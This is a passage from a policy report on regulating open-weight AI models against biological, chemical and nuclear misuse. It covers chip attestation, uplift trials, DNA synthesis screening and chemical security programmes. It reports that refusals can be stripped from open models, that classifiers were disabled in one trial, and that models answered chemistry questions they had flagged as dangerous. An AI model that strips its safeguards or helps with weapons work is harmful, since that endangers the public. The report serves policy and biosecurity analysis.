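| Host monitors and reports misuse | Could detect it | No effect | No effect |
| Host checks customers | Could identify the user | No effect | No effect |
| Cloud company checks customers | Identifies the host, not the user | Could identify the user afterwards | No effect |
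| US rule of November 2026 | No effect | No effect at this scale | No effect |
| Verification inside chips (a proposal) | Could confirm that the host runs an approved model | Could detect or slow an unapproved model | Works only if the machine has a new kind of chip |

The filter is the only existing measure in the table that could stop the request outright. But it would push a determined user towards the other two routes, so strict rules for hosts make more sense alongside identity checks for people who rent chips.

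### Verification inside chips

Some researchers want to build checks into hardware to stop people from evading controls by running models on their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. An outsider can verify the signature without trusting the chip's owner. Governments could limit how much computing a chip will do for software that lacks such a statement. Gomes also mentions ways for officials to check which country a chip is in, and suggests an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

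The proposal applies to future chips. The millions already in use lack the mechanism and will keep working for years, a problem Gomes acknowledges. It would also miss small models, because llama.cpp can run them on the ordinary processor in any computer. Extending verification to every laptop and phone would be a far bigger step than adding it to data-centre chips.

A chip that reports what it runs could severely harm its owner's privacy by revealing what they are doing. Whoever keeps the list of approved software could also use it to suppress a political group's model as easily as a dangerous one. Engineers could reduce the privacy risk by having the chip confirm only that what it runs is on the list, without identifying the software, but whoever keeps the list would still decide what goes on it. These risks may be worth taking in data centres, where companies already accept audits, but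 they are much harder to justify for home computers.

### When platform duties restrict weights

Most of the duties described here do not restrict the release of weights. A developer can still publish weights to anyone even if repositories must label altered models, hosts must filter requests and cloud companies must verify customers.

Identity checks on downloads come closer to a restriction. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports* argues that export controls on open models would force developers to run such checks and would destroy the core of open access. Checks end anonymous access, but the developer can still release the weights to the whole public if everyone who shows identification can download them. The rule restricts release if officials can refuse people, whether for their nationality or for any other reason. In both cases, once an approved person reposts the file, others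 can download it without a check.

A ban on hosting would have little effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that people can run at home, but for a model the size of Kimi it would come close to restricting the weights. Liability can have the same effect if it is so heavy that every host drops the model. That is a good reason to give hosts a defence if they have checked their customers and kept a working filter. Chips that block unapproved models would go further, since each model would in effect need a licence to run.

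The most direct restriction may come from China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If Beijing adopts them, Moonshot could lose the right to publish its next model abroad, regardless of US rules for the companies that host it.

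## Biological misuse

Duties on hosts and cloud companies have little effect once a model runs on a private machine. But a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at points that don't involve the model. The stakes of biological misuse are higher than for most other misuse because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack.

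### From intent to attack

| Stage | How a model might help | Where rules could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explaining the science, finding mistakes in a plan | Hosts' filters and reports, criminal law on conspiracy |
| Getting materials and equipment | Telling a beginner what a laboratory needs | Screening of DNA orders, checks on customers |
| Laboratory work | Suggesting why an experiment failed | Oversight of laboratories, colleagues who report concerns |
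| Release | Little beyond general planning | Policing and intelligence |
| Spread of the disease | Little | Surveillance, protective equipment, drugs and vaccines |

A biological attack fails if the attacker fails at any stage up to release. Knowledge and money have not been enough in the past. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. The risk from a model therefore depends mainly on how much it helps with the stages where people usually fail, above all the laboratory work.

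### What current open models know

The newest evidence covers only knowledge. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, with test results for its first open-weight model, Beam, and 12 other open models. Four of the tests measure biological knowledge. On three of these, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

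| Test | Subject | Human expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

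All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring 48.3% or higher. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, can run on a well-equipped workstation, so rules for hosts can't keep this level of knowledge away from someone with a few thousand dollars of hardware. In a computer exercise in DNA design, 11 of the models solved each of the ten targets at least once in three tries.

The human figures are only a rough guide, because on some tests the experts answered different questions, matched to their fields. Reflection AI also cautions that such scores don't show whether a model would help anyone succeed in a laboratory.

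Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", the rating it gives when a model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but four rivals scored within a point of it, so against this moving baseline it added almost nothing. The company filtered sexual content and personal data out of Beam's training material, but left filtering aimed at specific harms for future models.

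### Novices at a computer

A model's score doesn't show what a beginner can do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions and computer exercises. The study had 57 novices, according to a list of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The models were closed models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

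The models made novices much more accurate. After statistical adjustment, novices with models got just over 17% of the tasks right, compared with about 5% for those without. The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 41% and those without scored 10%. The gap was widest on the DNA design exercise, where the scores were 78% and 17%.

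Open models have since outscored the models in that study on several of these tests. In Reflection AI's results, even the weakest open model, working alone, scored higher on the pathogen test than the novices did with closed models in 2025, although the open models and the novices may have answered different versions of the test.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory results are much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers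 were off, which made the models somewhat like open-weight models running without a filter.

Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering participants or considerably helping them.

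Other measures suggest a small benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

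The trial was too small to test reliably whether AI helped, because the work was harder than anyone had predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. But models helped little in the trial, because novices often don't know what to ask or which answers are wrong. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

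The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches a closed model released a year after the trial ended, and open models now make few mistakes on at least one kind of DNA design. They may therefore help novices get past some of the errors that held people back in 2025, but they are less likely to make up for poor manual skills. The most important gap in the evidence is that no trial of comparable size appears to have tested 2026 models in a laboratory.

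Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

Better laboratory skills would raise the risk of an outbreak less than proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, but it fits with laboratory work being only one of several stages in causing an outbreak.

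### People with some training

People who already know some biology may be the most likely to benefit from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues give much the same explanation for why AI has helped professional researchers more than it helped the novices in their study.

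There is little direct evidence of how much AI models help with biological misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts gained nothing significant from Claude 3. A later trial measured a 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Sonnet 4. The trials had different designs, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to better models. The laboratory studies on the list either involved novices or had ten or fewer participants. Governments would learn more from a trial of biology graduates in a real laboratory than from another set of exam questions, although the trial would be expensive and its organisers would have to be careful about what they published.

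### Biological design models

Specialised open models are relevant to biological misuse, as well as chatbots. These models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and generate new sequences, which scientists use, for example, to design drugs or enzymes. In 2025 researchers used Evo, a family of these models, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked.

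Developers of biological AI models often publish the weights, and current laws barely cover these models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 2% of the American threshold. A model that outputs only DNA probably doesn't count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines, so it would also be exempt from the EU's basic duties.

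It would make more sense to base the duty on a model's training data than on a lower compute threshold. A developer who includes detailed data on human pathogens would have to test the model and report the results. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2. But many of those models are useful and harmless, and a small one trained on dangerous data could be more worrying than a large one. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which suggests that careful developers already consider the risks of their training data.

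In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center treat biological data, biological AI tools and general-purpose models as separate subjects for policy. The separation is sensible because biological design models, unlike chatbots, don't explain laboratory work to beginners, and until recently only specialists could operate them.

AI agents are weakening that second barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that agents built on language models can increasingly run some design workflows on their own, whereas earlier models could only give instructions. Agents also let experts try far more designs. Testing a chatbot or a design model alone could therefore miss what the two can do together, so a government that tests an open language model for biological risks should give it access to the published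 design tools.

Anyone who wants to use a design still has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and refuse or investigate any order that matches. They can also check that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to buy.

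Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies developed screening software in the years that followed (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed a screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework in May 2025.

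The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Companies previously vouched for themselves, but NIST will now test the systems and suppliers with simulated attacks.

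Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, are harder to control because no supplier checks each order. The policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

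The policy's main gap is that it does not cover those without federal funding, including private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but they don't have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

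*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but thought a determined attacker might get around the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule for benchtop machines does not cover machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. She added that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

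Congress could require screening across the whole gene synthesis market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules. It would make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The House has a similar bill. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version quickly.

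The politics look favourable. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies were asking for rules on another industry, which would burden them little. The DNA companies' support is stronger evidence, although the larger ones already pay for screening and would gain from a law that made their cheaper competitors do the same.

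### Screening outside the United States

Other countries are moving in the same direction, but most have not made screening compulsory. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Until the EU adopts that bill, its members have no common duty to screen.

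Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would not affect a small foreign supplier that sells only in its own region.

It is uncertain how much of the market already screens. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But the rest could include many small companies, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, counts companies instead. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences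 in realistic tests.

If the world met both goals exactly and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance that the supplier screened and caught the order would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the attacker knew which companies didn't screen, the chance would be zero. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies to keep criminals uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This is difficult when only some suppliers are covered, because researchers who have to buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified, and that information also reveals which ones are not. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid the problem, at least within one country.

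### AI-designed sequences

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so it may not recognise a dangerous protein that an AI tool has redesigned. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some screening programs failed to flag many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and most of them updated their products. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team did the study entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

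The episode is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and repaired it within months. It also shows that screening needs constant maintenance. The policy makes NIST's duty to test screening systems subject to available funds, so that duty will matter only if Congress pays for it.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's experimental method of putting a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, so that a DNA supplier can tell where a design came from. This could help with tools that run on a company's own servers. But someone who runs an open design model privately could probably skip the marking step, so a missing mark would not show that a protein was designed without AI.

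### Laboratories, surveillance and stockpiles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA screening and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against someone making a harmful agent from scratch, but warns that enforcement is not keeping up as making one gets easier. Governments need other defences against attackers who get past these safeguards.

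Customer checks catch people who can't show a connection to a real laboratory, but they do little about insiders. The FBI concluded that the person who posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Such a person would pass almost any customer check.

Oversight inside laboratories is the natural way to guard against insiders, but current American policy has a different purpose. In July 2026 the White House tightened the rules for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting high-risk work. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*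 (2026), the policy bans funding for seven kinds of experiment and sends doubtful projects to an independent board. Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

The policy mainly addresses accidents and reckless research. It may make dangerous work harder to hide in a university, but extending it to privately funded laboratories would take an act of Congress. Some scientists find it vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said it could turn out too loose or too strict.

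Once a disease is spreading, speed matters most. If infections double every five days, a surveillance system that finds an outbreak 15 days sooner finds it at an eighth of the size. Testing sewage and samples from sick patients can reveal a new disease within days or weeks of its arrival, but only where testing is already in place, and a national system takes years to set up.

A stockpile helps immediately if it contains the right supplies. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that vaccine would be no use against an unfamiliar virus. Masks and better ventilation help against nearly any airborne disease, so they are the safer investment when nobody can predict the threat.

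New vaccines take longest. In the COVID-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, and most of the world waited many months more for doses. Governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even that would allow 20 doublings at the rate above, though people would change their behaviour long before then.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

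Dario Amodei's main worry about open models in biology is what he calls a "strong attacker-defender asymmetry". In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he suggested that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as his example.

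The claim deserves to be taken seriously for contagious diseases. A health service has to vaccinate people one at a time, after trials that take months because researchers must wait to see how volunteers respond. AI can speed up vaccine design, which was already the quick part in 2020. It can do much less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing or to persuade reluctant patients.

The comparison is weaker on the attacker's side. In the 2025 trial, about one novice in 17 finished even a simplified version of the work, with the materials provided. This doesn't refute Amodei, who was writing about future models, but it shows how far ordinary people still were from posing the danger he describes. Whether suitable materials stay "widely available" also depends on policy, and his claim would be less true if every supplier screened its orders.

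A biological attacker has to succeed at every stage before release, so defenders can stop the attack at any of them. Amodei leaves out this advantage. Some defences also exist before an attack begins. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the ways AI can expand the available solutions deserve at least as much attention as the threat. Gronvall similarly wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

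The July 2026 open letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. This argument is less persuasive for pandemics than for computer security, because defenders against pandemics are shorter of trials, factories and trained staff than of AI. A vaccine company can also get a capable model from a closed provider, under a special agreement if necessary.

Open models have some defensive value in biology. Closed American models refuse many sensitive questions that legitimate virologists need to ask, and a laboratory in a poor country may be unable to pay for a closed model or unwilling to send patient data abroad. These benefits are modest, and governments could provide much of the same access through vetted accounts.

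Amodei is probably right about contagious agents if a model ever gives an ordinary person the ability to make one. The asymmetry is much smaller for diseases that don't spread between people, because doctors have to treat only those exposed. He wanted testing before release to settle the matter, but testing can measure only how much a model helps an attacker. Finding out how quickly a country could detect an outbreak and distribute masks and vaccines would take a national exercise, and the answer would differ between countries.

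### A novice, a trained group and a state

The rules described so far work very differently depending on who the attacker is. In this table, the trained group is a few people with biology degrees and some money.

| Duty | Lone novice | Trained group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses risks | No direct effect | No direct effect | None |
| Developer tests the model, with no power to block release | Helps if the developer removes dangerous abilities | Helps somewhat in the same case | None |
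| Deployer keeps safeguards on | Stops misuse of ordinary apps | Little | None |
| Repository labels or removes altered models | Delays the search for one | Little | None |
| Host filters requests and checks customers | Strong for very large models | Moderate, since the group can rent chips | None |
| Cloud company checks customers | Helps police afterwards | Helps police, unless the group uses a front company | None |
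| Suppliers screen DNA orders and customers | Strong where all suppliers screen | Moderate | Little |

Disclosure helps indirectly. If a developer reports that its model makes fewer mistakes in laboratory advice, governments know that they have less time to close the gaps in DNA screening. But compute thresholds may exempt the developers with the most to report. Reflection AI published biology results for Beam, although a compute threshold might have exempted it. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Later training may have taken it past the EU's threshold, but probably not the American one.

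Government testing currently does little to prevent biological misuse, because the US review has no biology benchmark and has so far exempted open models. A developer that gets a bad result in its own tests may still filter its training data before trying again. Filtering is the only model safeguard against this misuse that doesn't depend on who runs the copy.

Most deployers have no influence over a biological attack, because an attacker would not need their products, such as shopping assistants, to plan one. The exception is companies that let customers run experiments remotely, with robots doing the laboratory work, because they supply the manual skill that most novices in the trial lacked. As AI agents become able to send instructions to these laboratories, a duty to check each customer and experiment could become as important as DNA screening. The duty would apply to few enough companies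 to be enforceable.

Platform duties work best against novices, who are also the least likely to succeed. A host's filter would stop obvious questions. But gpt-oss-120b scored above the expert reference on pathogens and can be run without a host, so these duties can't be the main defence against people willing to learn how to run a model.

The trained group is the most worrying case. Its members can tell good answers from bad ones, can run a large model on rented chips under a company's name, and may have a real laboratory that would satisfy a DNA supplier. Screening the DNA sequences they order is most likely to catch them, followed by colleagues noticing something odd.

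None of these rules would stop a state. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme without AI, and a government today could train a model itself, make DNA and ignore foreign law. States also have more to lose, so the most likely restraint is fear of retaliation. That depends on whether investigators can trace an attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote a chapter to tracing attacks and treat it as a form of deterrence. Amodei thinks even China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

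Timing is the weakest point in relying on controls outside the model. The American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and even then it will not cover private buyers. Open models have recently taken three to ten months to match closed ones, depending on the test. The best closed models of December 2026 may therefore have open equivalents before the policy takes full effect. If a laboratory trial showed in the meantime that one of those closed models greatly helped people with modest training, governments would have a strong reason to delay open equivalents until every DNA supplier had to screen.

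## Chemical and nuclear misuse

A biological attacker can grow a small sample into a large one, and a contagious disease then spreads by itself. Chemical and nuclear attackers have neither advantage and need enough material at the start to do all the harm they intend, so controls on materials can achieve more against them than against biological attackers. How much more depends mainly on how many law-abiding people need the same materials.

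### What limits an attacker

| Weapon | Main obstacle | Legitimate users of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | A few, nearly all under guard |
| Radiological device | A strong radioactive source | Hospitals, factories, oil companies |
| Chemical weapon | Precursors, and the skill to use them | Much of industry |
| Biological weapon | Laboratory skill | Researchers and drug companies |

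Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. A terrorist group would have to steal the material or get it from a government, and a chatbot can't help much with either.

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes little technical knowledge, so a model would help little. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was, and four people died.

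Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. An attacker has to obtain the ingredients of a toxic agent, called precursors, and then carry out dangerous reactions competently. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose biological attacks failed, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had trained chemists and its own plant. Many precursors are also used to make plastics, pesticides and medicines, so governments can't simply ban their sale. Some industrial chemicals, such as chlorine, are toxic enough to use as they are.

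### Nuclear and radiological materials

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors compare each country's records of its nuclear material with what they find, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Most countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work at more sites.

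These safeguards are aimed at governments, and each country is responsible for protecting its own material from theft. The nuclear powers keep their military stocks outside inspection. Inspectors can also lose access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could not for months verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That uranium would help a bomb-maker far more than anything an open model could explain.

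Radioactive sources are harder to guard because thousands of hospitals and companies own them. A non-binding IAEA code of conduct ranks sources by danger and asks governments to license the owners and track the strongest sources. In 2022, the US Congress's auditors reported that they had used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers, which did not have to confirm licences with the regulator for sources of that strength.

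Governments can also remove some of the radioactive material. Congress has set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027, since X-ray machines can do the same job.

### Chemical materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, including newly invented agents that are not on any list.

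The lists, called schedules, determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and factories make many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out chemical weapons inspections. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by an expert advisory group, warns that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. It cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so an attacker would still have to work out how to make one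 of the molecules, get the precursors and survive the process.

The advisory group is concerned that a customer could plan a synthesis with an AI tool and pay a remote automated laboratory to carry it out, without buying or handling the precursors. Officials who watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of what was happening.

The OPCW suggests that companies selling synthesis-planning tools could verify their users, block dangerous requests and test the tools before release. It also recommends a list of warning signs, such as repeated high-risk requests or anonymous access for sensitive work. These signs show up in a company's records, so they would not reveal someone running an open tool privately. A remote laboratory would still receive any order that person placed, so requiring laboratories to check customers and experiments makes as much sense for chemistry as for biology.

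Inspections depend on honest declarations and steady funding. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the next year, but the Assad government kept using chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

The EU also controls the ingredients of explosives. Since 2021, it has barred members of the public from buying certain precursors above set concentrations, although governments may license some purchases. Business customers must show that they need the product for their trade. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, so an attempt to buy bomb ingredients could alert the authorities even if the buyer got instructions from a model running offline.

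The EU rule covers explosives but not poisons, while Britain's Poisons Act covers both. The United States has no comparable national rule for ordinary shoppers. In 2007, Congress ordered controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in several large bombings. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never finished them.

### The American programme that lapsed

From 2007 to 2023 the United States regulated security at its most dangerous chemical sites through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report to Congress, describes the programme and what has happened since. Officials had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors, who were supposed to visit every two years, found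 problems such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks.

The programme also checked staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. When it ended, it was vetting about 500,000 people and had identified 13 who were on the list. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each person identified, excluding companies' own costs. Being on the list doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, but the checks may also have deterred people from applying.

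Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). Kelly Murray, the official in charge of the work, said in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the lapse left the country without a compulsory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years.

Three years later, companies still decide for themselves how to protect these sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer require them to report which dangerous chemicals they hold. It offers voluntary help, but GAO found that its chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year and that most on-site assessments had stopped. CISA drafted a new risk assessment in February 2025 but has not issued it. Its last documented assessment dates from 2015.

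GAO recommended that CISA give companies a voluntary way to vet their staff. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, noting that the old programme's legal framework no longer existed. GAO accepted that a voluntary scheme would raise legal and practical problems, but pointed out that no private company can do this vetting instead.

### What is known about uplift

The best recent evidence on chemistry comes from DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with advice from the US testing centre CAISI (now CAISSI). The answer to each question could help either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. The best model scored about 67% by itself, so the graduates were probably not making full use of the models they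 had.

A 16-point gain on written questions matters, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a chemical weapon. In the largest biology trial, models that did very well on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. No public trial of similar size seems to have tested such help with laboratory chemistry.

The models also often identified a DualChem question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Their danger ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough. An attacker can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but these results suggest that the attacker may have little need to do so.

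Developers' warnings are weaker evidence about chemical risk than they appear to be. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a model that had triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic also assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers together. But Bengio and colleagues found that chemical evaluations had received less attention than biological ones, so a warning that covers both may be based mostly on evidence about biology. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model for biology and hacking, but not for chemistry.

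Some of the missing evidence would be hard to collect legally. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study whether AI can help with real weapons risk breaking national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers tend to test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as making a medicine. Governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI.

There is even less public evidence on nuclear weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear ones. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which it says developers and government testers now regard as credible, but not nuclear ones. Analysts probably leave out nuclear terrorism because the materials are hard to get, though secrecy must also be a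 reason.

At least one attacker has consulted a chatbot about explosives. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained information already available online. The case shows that attackers use chatbots, but not that ChatGPT made the attack possible.

### Nuclear-risk classifiers

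A private company can't easily test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because it isn't allowed to know which answers are right. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure setting, but the detailed results are not public.

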